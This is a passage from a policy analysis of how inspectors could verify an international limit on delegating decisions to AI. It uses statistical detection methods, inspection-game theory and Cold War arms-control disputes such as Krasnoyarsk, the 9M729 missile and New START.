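| 4 | Cheats | 5 | 0.07 |
| 5 | Cheats | 7 | 2.14 |
| 6 | Cheats | 4 | 1.21 |
| 7 | Cheats | 6 | 2.28 |
| 8 | Cheats | 8 | 5.35 |
| 9 | Cheats | 5 | 5.42 |
| 10 | Cheats | 7 | 7.49 (alarm) |

No month comes near the ten cases that the monthly rule requires, and month 6 looks like a month without cheating. The sum still raises the alarm in the seventh month of cheating. At this alarm level, the sum takes just under seven months on average to detect the cheater, while the monthly rule takes about 12. Both raise a false alarm roughly once a decade.

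| Rule | Cheater detected within 3 months | Cheater detected within 12 months | False alarm within 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 or more cases in a month | 23% | 65% | 9% |
| 65 or more cases in a year | 0% | 81% | 1% |
| Running sum reaches 7 | 24% | about 89% | about 10% |

The table somewhat favors the yearly total because it assumes that cheating starts on the first day of the year. The running sum doesn't depend on the start date, but it gives false alarms much more often. Raising its alarm level from 7 to 10 would cut them to roughly one every 30 years and lengthen the average detection delay to between nine and ten months. Governments can choose how to balance false alarms against delay, but the choice depends on how likely an alarm is to be right, which can't be determined from these percentages alone. The IAEA has long had to investigate many discrepancies that turn out to be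 innocent. Krass (1985), in *Verification*, reports that its inspectors found 420 anomalies in 1983 and that the agency had satisfactorily explained all but one by the time it published its annual report.

### Meeting the two deadlines

Cumulative methods do reasonably well against the 13-month deadline for compounding growth. The yearly total is available a month before the deadline if the cheating began at the start of the accounting year, and the running sum has about a 92 percent chance of raising an alarm by month 13 whenever the cheating began. An 8 percent chance of missing a dangerous violation is uncomfortable but close to the IAEA's target for plutonium.

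Neither the yearly total nor the running sum meets the 3.5-month deadline for accelerating growth. The yearly total isn't available by then, and the running sum has a 24 percent chance of detecting the cheater in three inspections, hardly better than the monthly rule. Even a test designed for this deadline, which adds up the first three months and raises an alarm at 21 cases, would detect the cheater only 27 percent of the time. Three months produce too few suspicious records for any calculation to detect the cheater reliably.

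Sampling more files makes a slow drift easier to detect. If inspectors sample 800 decisions a month instead of 200, they expect 16 suspicious cases from an honest state and 24 from a cheater. An alarm set at 26 or more cases has about a 37 percent chance of catching the cheater each month, with a false alarm rate of 1.3 percent. Raising the threshold to 27 keeps the false alarm rate at the original 0.8 percent but lowers the monthly chance of detection to about 30 percent. Over three months, the chance of detection is 75 percent with a threshold of 26 and 65 percent with a threshold of 27.

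Adding up the monthly results works here too. Three months of the larger sample contain 2,400 decisions, as many as a year of the smaller one, so a three-month total has the same 81 percent chance of detection and 1 percent chance of a false alarm. That total is available two weeks before the deadline. The larger sample therefore works about as well against accelerating growth as the original does against compounding growth, but the state has to open 800 files of secret research to foreigners every month. Drawing the original 200 files in weekly batches of 50 would not have this effect, because each batch would be too small to reveal a slow drift.

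The cheater can respond by going more slowly. Suppose it delegates half as much, so that 2.5 percent of its records look suspicious and inspectors see an average of five cases in a sample of 200. The yearly total now has only a 28 percent chance of triggering an alarm. Whether slowing down helps the cheater depends on how its advantage grows. Under compounding growth, a cheater at half speed needs about 44 months to build a 20 percent lead, which leaves inspectors 34 months of cases to add up. Their total would catch it about two times in three, at a false alarm rate of about 1 percent. Under accelerating growth, slowing down delays the cheater only a little and makes it much harder to detect. It needs only 18.5 months to build the same lead, which leaves nine full months of inspections, and their total would catch it about one time in five.

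### When the honest rate changes

A cumulative sum adds up deviations from the expected rate, which may be wrong. If lawful use of AI raises the honest rate from 2 to 2.5 percent, inspectors will see an average of five cases a month, slightly above the allowance of 4.93. *S* then no longer tends to fall back to zero, and it eventually sets off a false alarm. The yearly total would wrongly indicate cheating in 28 percent of years.

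Larger samples make this worse, because more data reduces random error but not an error in the baseline, which is the same in every file. With 800 files a month, a yearly test with a 1 percent false alarm rate at the old baseline would flag the honest state more than four times out of five at the new baseline.

Nuclear inspectors know this as systematic error. An instrument that reads slightly high does so every time, so the cumulative discrepancy grows steadily even if nothing is stolen. Cipiti and colleagues handle it with a learning period, during which their system measures the normal slope of the discrepancies and subtracts it. This is a sensible way to correct an instrument, but if a state is already cheating when the learning period begins, the system would subtract the cheating as well.

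Inspectors could instead watch people make some decisions and check how many of the resulting records look suspicious. But the honest rate is low, so they would need to watch about 3,100 decisions to get the standard error down to a quarter of a percentage point, and a lawful drift to 2.5 percent is only half a point above the original baseline. People would probably also write fuller notes while foreign inspectors watched, which would make the measured baseline too low.

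### Who chooses the files

The calculations assume that the 200 files are a random sample of all reserved decisions, but the inspected state keeps the files. The IAEA's list of concealment methods includes falsifying records, replacing stolen items with dummies, and borrowing material from another facility for an inspection. Burr and colleagues describe a subtler method, in which a thief removes plutonium solution from a tank and replaces it with a liquid of the same density, so the level and density readings stay normal. They add that nobody yet has an approach for authenticating the operator's process data for international safeguards.

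Records are easier to fake than plutonium. A state could leave some AI-made decisions off the list from which inspectors draw, reclassify them as matters the agreement doesn't cover, or have AI write convincing notes before the inspectors arrive. If it keeps only half of the excess suspicious records out of the sample, the visible rate falls from 3 to 2.5 percent and the yearly chance of detection drops from 81 to 28 percent, though the state delegates as much as before.

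The most useful idea to borrow here is probably the record-keeping behind near-real-time accounting. The state would register each reserved decision within a day, in a log that it could not alter, and inspectors would pick entries at random much later. This would make it harder for the state to tidy up only the files that inspectors were going to read. It would not reveal decisions that the state never registered. Inspectors would need another way to find those, such as comparing the log with the number of large training runs.

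### Small breaches in many places

Evidence of cheating can be spread across places as well as over time. Norman and Baute (2021), in *Detecting Nuclear Material Diversion At The State-level*, observe that the IAEA evaluates material unaccounted for (MUF) separately for each *material balance area*, a part of a plant or other site with its own account, although a state's undertaking covers all its nuclear activities. A state could divert a little material from each area and stay below the alarm level in all of them.

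Suppose the yearly sample of 2,400 decisions comes equally from ten laboratories. Each honest laboratory would produce 4.8 suspicious cases on average, and each dishonest one 7.2. If inspectors test the laboratories separately and want to keep the overall false alarm rate near 1 percent, they have to set the alarm at 13 cases in any one laboratory. A state that cheats equally in all ten then has a 28 percent chance of being caught. If inspectors pool the files from all ten laboratories, the chance returns to 81 percent.

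Pooling works less well than separate tests if the state concentrates its cheating. If all 24 extra cases came from one laboratory, the separate tests would almost certainly find them, while the pooled test would still miss them one time in five. Burr and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated a plant with 14 streams of measurements. The highest of the 14 running sums was better than their average for detecting a loss from a single stream, but the average was better when the loss was spread across many. Inspectors should therefore run both tests and divide the permitted false alarms between them.

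Small breaches are harder to add up when they are of different kinds. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the verification of large-scale AI computing into subgoals, such as confirming that declared uses comply with the rules and that no undeclared data centers exist. As a rule of thumb, they treat a verification regime as only as strong as its weakest subgoal, because a rational cheater will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection. They acknowledge that this overlooks a cheater who uses several routes at once, such as running some unreported work in a declared data center and some in a hidden one. Each violation may be too small to count as large-scale, even though the two together are large enough. They also expect inspections based on random sampling to have trouble distinguishing small violations from statistical noise.

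Using several routes isn't necessarily safer for the cheater. If two independent routes each carry a 30 percent chance of detection, the overall chance is 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51 percent. If one skilled security service conceals both, however, both routes may be detected or missed together, and the overall chance stays near 30 percent. Baker and colleagues likewise say that the result depends on how likely detection is on each route and how strongly the chances are correlated.

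Their remedy is a buffer, such as a threshold for each subgoal at half the level that matters overall. A delegation limit could use one too. The two routes to cheating might be hidden delegation in the declared laboratories and a secret laboratory that does not appear in the log. Since a 20 percent lead is dangerous, inspectors would aim to detect either violation before it produced a 10 percent lead.

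A buffer of that size would use up most of the time available for detection. At the original rate of compounding growth, a single route produces a 10 percent lead in about 11.4 months. Deciding and responding takes nine of those months, which would leave inspectors less than two and a half months for detection instead of 13. Under accelerating growth, a 10 percent lead takes eight months, so even an alarm on the first day would come too late.

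## Deciding how much evidence justifies an accusation

If a state is cheating, the yearly test has an 81 percent chance of catching it. A government considering an accusation needs to know how likely it is that the state is cheating, given that the test has raised an alarm. That probability is not necessarily 81 percent, because it also depends on how likely cheating was before the alarm.

### How often an alarm is right

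Suppose the honest state thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its rival cheats in a given year. (This figure is illustrative, like the others in the example.) The test has a false alarm rate of 0.87 percent. In 10,000 such years, the rival would cheat in 500, and the test would catch it in 405 of them. The rival would comply in the other 9,500, and the test would raise a false alarm in about 83. The chance that an alarm is right is therefore

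(0.05 × 0.81) / (0.05 × 0.81 + 0.95 × 0.0087) = 83 percent.

Now suppose inspectors test 50 organizations separately, with a full yearly sample from each, and each has a 0.5 percent chance of cheating. The chance that an alarm is right falls to

(0.005 × 0.81) / (0.005 × 0.81 + 0.995 × 0.0087) = 32 percent.

The test is as good as before, but two alarms in three are now false because so few of the organizations cheat. There are also more chances for a mistake. If all 50 comply, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − (1 − 0.0087)^50 = 35 percent. (The 0.87 percent comes from the usual bell-curve approximation. An exact Poisson calculation gives 1.1 percent, which changes the three results to 79, 27 and 43 percent.)

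An alarm from the yearly test multiplies the odds of cheating by 0.81/0.0087, or about 93, whatever they were before. An official who thought there was a 20 percent chance of cheating should now be 96 percent sure, while a colleague who started at 1 percent should be at 48 percent, so both can reason correctly from the same alarm and still disagree. An alarm from the running sum multiplies the odds by only about 9, which raises a 5 percent chance of cheating to about 32 percent.

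The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study for the US Congress, used the example of marks on a frozen river to show how prior expectations affect the interpretation of evidence. Whether the marks show that somebody crossed depends partly on how thick the ice is and whether there is anything worth having on the other side. This reasoning is sound, but it can also excuse prejudice. In a 1985 study for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Krass warned that states tend to use evidence to reinforce their existing attitudes. He noted that three American administrations had reported excellent Soviet compliance with the SALT agreements, and that the Reagan administration then rejected the agreements on the same evidence.

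An alarm should therefore lead to a follow-up inquiry before any accusation. Suppose the inquiry confirms cheating in 80 percent of cases where it occurred and in 10 percent of cases where it did not. A positive result then multiplies the odds of cheating by 8, which raises a probability of 32 percent to 79 percent and one of 83 percent to about 98 percent.

However, the follow-up has to use a different kind of evidence. If lawful use of AI has raised the honest rate to 2.5 percent, only 13 percent of alarms will be correct. Inspectors who haven't noticed the change will still believe that 83 percent are correct, and a new sample of files will mislead them in the same way. The United States made a similar mistake about Soviet nuclear tests and took more than a decade to correct it.

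### The dispute over the 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in July 1974, limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Neither country ratified it for many years, but both said they would observe the limit. In a March 1987 report to Congress, the Reagan administration said that a number of Soviet tests constituted "a likely violation of legal obligations" under the treaty.

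The charge rested mainly on *seismic magnitude*, a logarithmic measure of the size of the waves that an explosion sends through the Earth. American seismologists had worked out the relation between magnitude and yield from explosions of known size, many of them in Nevada. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, give it for large Nevada explosions as

log₁₀(yield in kilotons) = 1.25 × magnitude − 4.95.

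Some years after 1976, the largest Soviet tests were reaching a magnitude of about 6.2. A test of that magnitude in Nevada would have a yield of about 630 kilotons.

But the main Soviet test site was in eastern Kazakhstan, where the rock is old, cold and solid, and transmits seismic waves strongly. Nevada is geologically young, and the hot, possibly partly molten rock beneath it absorbs much of an explosion's energy. An explosion at the Kazakh site therefore looks much larger from a distance than an equal one in Nevada. To correct for this, an analyst subtracts the difference, or *bias*, from the Soviet magnitude before using the Nevada formula. Because the magnitude scale is logarithmic, a small change in the correction makes a large change in the estimated yield.

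| Correction to a magnitude of 6.2 | Estimated yield |
|---|---|
| None | 631 kilotons |
| 0.20 | 355 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 230 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 173 kilotons |

The US government adopted a correction of 0.20 in 1977, although Evernden and Marsh say that the evidence already pointed to at least 0.40. If the true figure was 0.45, a legal 150-kiloton test in Kazakhstan would have looked like one of about 310 kilotons.

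Seismologists had good evidence for the larger correction because they could also estimate yields from long surface waves. The usual magnitude is measured from body waves, which pass through the deep rock that differs between the two sites. That rock hardly affects long surface waves. For 33 Soviet explosions, yields estimated from uncorrected body waves were three to four times as large as those estimated from surface waves. A correction of 0.45 made the two estimates agree for the Kazakh tests, and a separate method based on the waves' arrival times produced the same correction.

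The government was slow to accept this. In *Small Earthquake Near Russian Test Site Leads to U.S. Charges of Cheating*, Sykes (1997) recalls serving on a panel that reviewed the official method in the late 1970s for the Air Force center that monitored Soviet tests. After a majority concluded that the method overestimated the yields, the center never asked the panel to meet again. Sykes, a seismologist at Columbia University, took part in the dispute and supported test bans, but two of his colleagues there, Richards and Kim (1997), also describe more than ten years of argument before the procedure changed.

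The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the Carter administration had introduced the correction to avoid confronting Moscow, and so had turned apparent violations of around 300 kilotons into compliance. Suspicion is reasonable when a government changes its method and a violation disappears. The foundation also pointed out that most of the tests that seemed too large came from one area, Shagan River in eastern Kazakhstan, but this is weak evidence of cheating because an error caused by the local rock would produce the same pattern.

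Even with the better correction, Evernden and Marsh found that the five largest Kazakh tests still averaged about 175 kilotons. They thought the tests might have been slightly over the limit, the bias might be even larger, or local rock or small errors in the formula might explain the difference.

The Office of Technology Assessment reported that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests since 1974 had best estimates above the 150-kiloton limit, depending on the method. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many seemed to exceed the limit. Random error alone would produce such cases, as in the example of the 50 honest organizations. If a country conducts 20 tests at exactly 150 kilotons, and each estimate has a 95 percent chance of being within a factor of two of the truth, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one estimate will be 225 kilotons or more. The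 study concluded that all the estimates were consistent with both countries observing the limit.

More measurements from the same distant stations would have reduced the random error but not the bias. To reduce the bias, somebody had to measure an explosion in Kazakhstan whose yield was known independently. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, each country set off a nuclear explosion near the limit at its own test site and let the other measure it from close by.

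The Americans favored CORRTEX, a method that uses an electrical cable in a hole beside the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and how fast the cable shortens shows how large the explosion was. This estimate doesn't depend on how well the deep rock carries waves to stations thousands of kilometers away, so comparing it with the distant seismic readings gives the bias, which analysts can also use to reinterpret records of earlier tests. Sykes credits the experiment with finally settling the dispute, and according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, its success led to the treaty's ratification on December 11, 1990.

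A delegation limit would need a similar calibration, in which inspectors watched both people and AI make some decisions. The two states would have to do this before anyone made an accusation, because afterwards the accused would have little reason to cooperate and the accuser would have a position to defend.

### The tremor near Novaya Zemlya

On August 16, 1997, seismic stations detected a small tremor near Novaya Zemlya, the Arctic islands where Russia had its nuclear test site. A year earlier, Russia had signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions. According to RFE/RL, satellites had shown unusual activity at the site, and CIA analysts first told senior officials that the tremor was a nuclear explosion. The story reached the newspapers on August 28. Russia denied the accusation and demanded an apology.

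The tremor had come from under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometers from the site. A leading Norwegian seismologist had told the Pentagon so on August 21, a week before the story broke. The waves also didn't match an explosion. In an earthquake, rock slides along a fault, which produces stronger shear waves relative to compression waves than an explosion does, and a station in Finland had recorded strong shear waves. Richards and Kim add that an aftershock followed four hours later, and that a small nuclear test would not have produced a detectable one.

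The US government nevertheless took more than two months to rule out a nuclear test, according to the Arms Control Association's *CIA Says Seismic Event Near Russian Test Site Not a Nuclear Explosion* (1997). The CIA's *Review of Activity and Events Related to Russian Nuclear Test Site* (1997), released on November 4, said the tremor was almost certainly not nuclear and had no connection with the activity at the site. The review left open whether the tremor was an earthquake or a non-nuclear explosion, although most seismologists who had studied it thought it was plainly an earthquake.

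The activity was weak evidence of whether Russia was cheating, although it seemed to support the analysts' other piece of evidence. Russia was probably preparing or conducting *subcritical* experiments, which the treaty allows. These involve no nuclear chain reaction but need much of the same equipment as a real test. False alarms like this one were not rare. Sykes counts five small earthquakes around Novaya Zemlya since 1986, and US defense officials had described at least four of them as suspicious or unclear. He suspects that some officials wanted to discredit the test ban. He may be right, but false alarms would occur even without that motive, because a network sensitive enough to detect very small tests will also pick up many small earthquakes, and an honest analyst in a hurry will misjudge some of them.

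### When the rival reacts to the inspector

The calculations above use a fixed chance of cheating, but a rival can adjust its behavior to the inspector's rules. Mathematicians study this with *inspection games*, in which an inspector and an inspected party each choose the best reply to the other's strategy.

Melvin Dresher devised one of the earliest inspection games in the 1960s. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) describes a game in which the inspector has fewer inspections than there are periods to inspect, and the other party, which can count the visits, may violate the rules once. Suppose there are one inspection and two periods, and the violator gains 1 if it escapes, loses 1 if it is caught, and gets 0 if it obeys the rules. If the inspector always comes in the same period, the violator can safely cheat in the other. The inspector's best plan is to come in the first period with probability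 1/3 and otherwise wait for the second. Violating in the first period then earns the violator an average of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Waiting also earns an average of 1/3, because the violator can cheat safely in the second period if the inspection has been used, which happens one time in three, and otherwise obeys the rules.

Michael Maschler added the idea of *inspector leadership*. If the inspector can commit in advance to such a plan, and the other party believes it, the other party does best to act legally as long as any inspections remain. The inspector gains by letting the other party know the odds of an inspection but not the day.

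Rudolf Avenhaus and Morton Canty, among others, extended these games to inspections that can go wrong. In the version that Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, sets out, a state gains *d* if it cheats and escapes, loses *b* if it is caught, and loses a smaller amount *f* if it complies and suffers a false alarm. Let β be the chance that the inspector misses a violation and α the chance of a false alarm. Complying is at least as good as cheating if

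β ≤ (*b* − *f*α) / (*b* + *d*).

False alarms weaken deterrence in this formula, because a state that may be accused anyway gains less by complying. The more a state stands to gain by cheating, the smaller the share of violations the inspector can miss and still deter it.

Suppose a false alarm harms the state half as much as being caught. If the gain from undetected cheating equals the loss from being caught, the inspector can miss almost half of all violations and still deter them, so the yearly test, which misses 19 percent, is good enough. If the gain is five times the loss, the inspector can miss only 16.6 percent, and the test misses slightly too many. Lowering the alarm level from 65 suspicious cases to 64 fixes this by cutting the misses to just under 16 percent, but it raises false alarms from 0.87 to about 1.3 percent.

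Avenhaus finds that an inspector who can make a credible announcement should choose the lowest false alarm rate at which the rival no longer gains from cheating. The rival cheats if the rate is any lower, while a higher rate burdens the inspector with more false alarms and deters no further cheating.

The result depends on the commitment. If the inspector is free to skip inspections, compliance can't last. Inspecting a state that never cheats produces only false alarms, so the inspector would stop, and the state would then start to cheat. In the model's equilibrium, the state cheats some of the time. If a false alarm hurts the inspector five times as much as catching a violation helps, the formula gives a chance of cheating of about 5 percent, the prior in the example. A government that visibly fears false alarms may therefore help to cause the cheating it is trying to detect.

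These results are a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size, because the model assumes the inspector knows what cheating is worth to the rival. For hidden delegation, nobody knows that even roughly.

### What a false accusation costs

An accuser usually has to show some of its evidence, which can reveal how the accuser got it. Krass thought that a violator's uncertainty about what the other side can see is a deterrent, so each disclosure weakens that deterrent. Disclosure is also a problem for an honest state that is accused, because it might have to open its most secret research to a rival to prove that people made its decisions. It will be tempted to think the rival accused it to get that access.

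The accused may also retaliate by making a charge of its own, obstructing inspections or refusing new ones, and enough false alarms could end the agreement. An accuser can also do damage by what it declines to do. Doubts about Soviet yields helped keep the Senate from ratifying the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, and ratification would have started an exchange of data on geology and calibration shots. The suspicion therefore delayed some of the information that might have resolved it, although many experts doubted the value of data that the United States could not check for itself.

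False alarms also make leaders less willing to act on real ones. Sykes worried that the United States was "crying wolf" and would not be believed when a violation was genuine. If leaders ignored half of all alarms, the yearly test's effective detection rate would fall from 81 to about 40 percent. In Avenhaus's model, a state that would gain as much from cheating as it would lose by being caught would then cheat.

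### The case for a low alarm level

A serious argument for accepting these harms is that when the gains from cheating compound, a missed violation does more harm the longer it continues, while a false alarm may do about the same harm whenever it occurs. Avenhaus and Krieger (2011), in *Unannounced Interim Inspections*, model a nuclear plant in which the violator's gain grows with the time until detection and each false alarm causes a fixed loss. They conclude that inspectors may ignore false alarms when choosing inspection times.

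Expressed as a rule, the same idea is that a government should accuse when the probability of cheating exceeds *F*/(*F* + *M*), where *F* is the harm from a false accusation and *M* is the harm from failing to act on a real violation. If the two harms are equal, the government needs to be more than 50 percent sure. If a missed violation is ten times as harmful, the threshold falls to about 9 percent. In that case, even the alarms that indicate a 32 percent probability of cheating would justify an accusation.

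The difficulty is how quickly false alarms multiply as inspectors lower the alarm level.

| Suspicious cases needed in a year | Cheater detected | False alarm | Alarm is right (one rival, 5% prior) | Alarm is right (50 organizations, 0.5% prior each) | At least one false alarm among 50 honest organizations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 81% | 0.87% | 83% | 32% | 35% |
| 61 | 91% | 3.6% | 57% | 11% | 84% |
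| 57 | 97% | 11% | 32% | 4% | 99.7% |

Avenhaus and Krieger can treat the harm from a false alarm as fixed because they assume that inspectors clear up the alarm and the game continues. That assumption is plausible for a measurement error in a plant, but much less so between two great powers, where the tenth false accusation would probably do more harm than the first.

The rule for accusing also leaves out the option of checking first. A discreet inquiry does far less harm than an accusation, so it makes sense to start one at a much lower probability of cheating. Inspectors could start an inquiry at 57 cases while their government waited for stronger evidence before accusing anyone. This answers most of the argument for a low alarm level, provided there is time for an inquiry.

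Under compounding growth, there is time to confirm an alarm before accusing, because the 13-month deadline already sets aside three months for confirming and deciding. Under accelerating growth, setting aside those three months leaves time for only three inspections. If the honest state accuses as soon as the alarm sounds, it can use six, which raises the running sum's chance of an alarm from 24 percent to more than half. But at a prior of 5 percent, about two in three of those accusations would be false. The money and political effort would be better spent on making confirmation faster, for instance by agreeing in advance that an alarm lets inspectors open a year's worth of extra files within a few weeks.

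## Handling ambiguous evidence

Inspectors who open a year's worth of extra files might find that an officer approved 300 AI recommendations in a row, each within about four seconds. They would have excellent data, but the two states could still disagree about whether anyone had broken the agreement.

The parties might disagree about the facts. For example, a log might record when an officer approved each recommendation, but not whether he had read it the evening before. A list of the files he had opened would help.

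The parties might agree on the facts but disagree about the text. If the agreement requires a person to "make" each decision but sets no minimum time for review, the accused state can argue that a four-second approval is still a decision. More logs would not settle this, because the dispute is about what it means to "make" a decision.

Or they might agree that the officer broke the rule but disagree about intent. His commander may have told him to sign everything, or his workload may have tripled while he did his best to keep up.

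Intent affects the right response, since a state that has drifted into a violation is more likely to correct it when told. But the state's lead grows just as fast whether or not anybody planned the violation. In *Technology and politics*, a chapter of his 1985 SIPRI study, Krass sorted arms control violations by military significance and by intent, and found it virtually impossible to think of one that was both significant and unintentional. He gave a minor example of an unintentional violation, in which CIA researchers kept samples of biological toxins after President Nixon ordered their destruction. Nobody deploys hundreds of missiles by accident, but a research organization could delegate decisions to AI on a dangerous scale without intending to, through many small choices about what to read before signing.

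### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, so that neither side could use them to direct a nationwide missile defense. It exempted radars that track objects in space. In July 1983 an American satellite detected a ten-story radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk. *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, a press clipping from 1985, places the radar more than 700 kilometers from the nearest border. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol* reports that construction had begun several years earlier, but cloud and the long Arctic night had delayed its discovery.

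The radar's location was clear, so the dispute was about its purpose. The Soviet government said it would track objects in space. In a December 1986 note, later published by George Washington University, the Soviet official Vitaly Katayev conceded that the radar contradicted the treaty because its antenna faced inward, and noted that the Americans disputed the space-tracking explanation.

The dispute nevertheless lasted almost three more years. In July 1988 the Soviet government offered to dismantle the radar if the United States would observe the treaty for another nine or ten years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*. That October it stopped construction and proposed a space research center instead. Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze called the radar an "open violation" in October 1989. He said the leadership had needed four years to "sort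 out matters with this station", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Admit Radar Station Violated Pact*.

Pride caused part of the delay. An ambassador quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post* called the radar a matter of "face", with the Americans determined to extract an admission that the Soviets were determined not to give. The State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a memo to Secretary of State George Shultz, suggested an easier solution, in which the Soviets could dismantle the radar and salvage some of their investment for other uses.

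The American accusers were right about the breach but may have been wrong about the motive. Some experts inferred from the location that Moscow was preparing a nationwide missile defense. Katayev's note gives a more ordinary purpose, covering the northeastern direction from which missiles might come. Saving money is also a plausible motive, since an American official conceded in 1985 that a lawful site on the periphery would have cost somewhat more. People could disagree about intent even when the violation was the size of a ten-story building, and a change in how officers review recommendations would leave much more room for disagreement.

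### The missile that Russia tested in two ways

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, but it allowed a party to test a missile over such distances from a fixed launcher if the missile was intended for ships or aircraft. According to *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation*, Russia used this provision as cover by flying the 9M729 missile well over 500 kilometers from a fixed launcher, then less than 500 kilometers from a mobile one. Each series of tests could look lawful by itself, but together they let Russia develop a banned missile.

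A state could delegate decisions to AI through practices that the agreement permits individually. For example, a laboratory might have AI draft every proposal, give reviewers a target of 30 seconds for each one, and require a page of reasons for every rejection but none for an approval. An inspector who checks these practices one at a time will find nothing wrong, although together they leave the decision to AI.

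The United States raised concerns about the missile with Russia in 2013 and publicly accused it of a violation in 2014. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2018) reports that the United States gave Russia the names of the companies involved, the internal designation of the launcher's chassis and the coordinates of the tests. Russia denied the accusation and asked for more information, which Coats interpreted as an attempt to learn how the United States had found out. The Arms Control Association reported that Russia also made countercharges about American missile defenses and drones. The treaty's forum for disputes, the Special Verification Commission, met in November 2016 without progress and again in December 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service.

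Russia acknowledged the missile only after the United States published its designation in late 2017, and then maintained that its range was legal. Russian officials put the range at 480 kilometers. By late 2018 Russia had fielded several battalions of the missile, and the United States left the treaty in 2019.

Coats spoke for a government that was preparing to leave the treaty, and he did not publish the intelligence behind his claim. Later evidence supports his claim about the missile's range. Ukrainian prosecutors said that a 9M729 fired in October 2025 flew more than 1,200 kilometers, according to The Jerusalem Post. It was one of 23 that Russia had fired at Ukraine since August, according to a Ukrainian official cited in Reuters' *Russia uses missile in Ukraine that led Trump to quit nuclear treaty* (2025). This evidence came 12 years after the first American complaint and six years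 after the treaty collapsed.

The missile is a closer parallel to hidden delegation than the radar because Russia kept gaining from the program while the dispute continued. Each answer to a request for more information took time and risked exposing an American source.

### A small excess of warheads

New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads. Russia stopped allowing inspections in 2022 and stopped providing data in 2023. The US government's *New START Treaty Annual Implementation Report* covering 2024 says that Russia was probably close to the limit for much of the year and "may have exceeded" it by a small number at times. American officials had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limit. They called the possible excess a "serious compliance concern" but did not find that Russia's noncompliance threatened American national security.

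This is a sensible use of the adequacy standard, since an excess of ten warheads, for example, would be less than 1 percent of the limit. The dispute was about facts that satellites could not establish. Under the treaty, inspectors chose a missile at a base and counted the warheads on it, and notifications showed when missiles moved into or out of service. Without these inspections and notifications, even ordinary movements, such as a submarine entering long maintenance, made the total uncertain. The US government acknowledged that inspections and data would not have removed all the uncertainty.

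American officials were much firmer about the missing inspections and data. They could not tell whether Russia had 1,545 warheads or 1,560, but they knew it had admitted no inspectors, and they found that to be an outright violation. This suggests that a delegation limit should include duties whose breach is easy to see, such as keeping a log and producing it on request. A state that withheld the log would then clearly be in violation, even if nobody could establish how much it had delegated.

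| | Krasnoyarsk radar | 9M729 missile | New START warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the United States saw | An inward-facing radar far from the border | Long flights from a fixed launcher and short ones from a mobile launcher | Too little data to confirm the total |
| Main disagreement | The radar's purpose | The missile's range | Whether Russia was slightly over the limit |
| Length of the dispute | Just over 6 years | About 6 years | Not settled in the report on 2024 |
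| Outcome | Admission and dismantling | American withdrawal | Treaty expired in February 2026 |

### The Standing Consultative Commission

In December 1972, before any of these cases, the United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission to consider questions about compliance and "related situations which may be considered ambiguous". It met privately in Geneva at least twice a year, with diplomats and technical experts on both sides. It could not rule on disputes, so every solution needed both governments' consent.

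The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979) contains the fullest public account of the Standing Consultative Commission's early record. The witnesses were Robert Buchheim, the American commissioner, and Sidney Graybeal, his predecessor. The United States had raised eight issues, and Buchheim reported that in every case the Soviets had stopped the activity or new information had removed the concern.

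The cases ended in quite different ways:

- In 1973 the United States saw silos of an unfamiliar design. The Soviets said that they were for controlling launches. Further intelligence supported this, and the United States closed the matter in early 1977.
- In 1973 and 1974 an air defense radar appeared to be tracking ballistic missiles, which might have meant that the Soviets were testing it for missile defense. They denied any violation, but the activity stopped soon after the United States complained.
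- The Soviets deployed the SS-19, a missile larger than the United States thought the 1972 agreement allowed. But that agreement did not define a "heavy" missile, and the Soviets had rejected the American definition. Negotiators settled the question by writing a definition into SALT II.
- By early 1976 the Soviets were late in dismantling 41 old launchers. They admitted it before the Americans could raise it, and agreed that no more submarines with replacement missiles would begin sea trials until they had caught up.

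The Soviets, too, complained that American crews were working under large shelters that hid missile silos from Soviet satellites. The United States insisted that the shelters were only for bad weather, but it cut their size by almost half in 1977 and stopped using them in 1979.

Privacy probably contributed a good deal to these results. Graybeal told the senators that the two sides could clarify a doubtful situation without outsiders immediately concluding there had been a violation. A government could also change its behavior without admitting a violation, as the Soviets did with the air defense radar. This was harder at Krasnoyarsk because the accusation was public.

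The record calls for some caution because both witnesses had led the American side of the commission, and the Carter administration wanted the Senate to approve SALT II. Richard Perle, an assistant secretary of defense under Reagan, complained in 1985 that the Carter administration had resolved its concerns by accepting what the Soviets had done. That fairly describes the SS-19 case, in which the new definition let the Soviets keep the missile, but not the radar tests, which ended.

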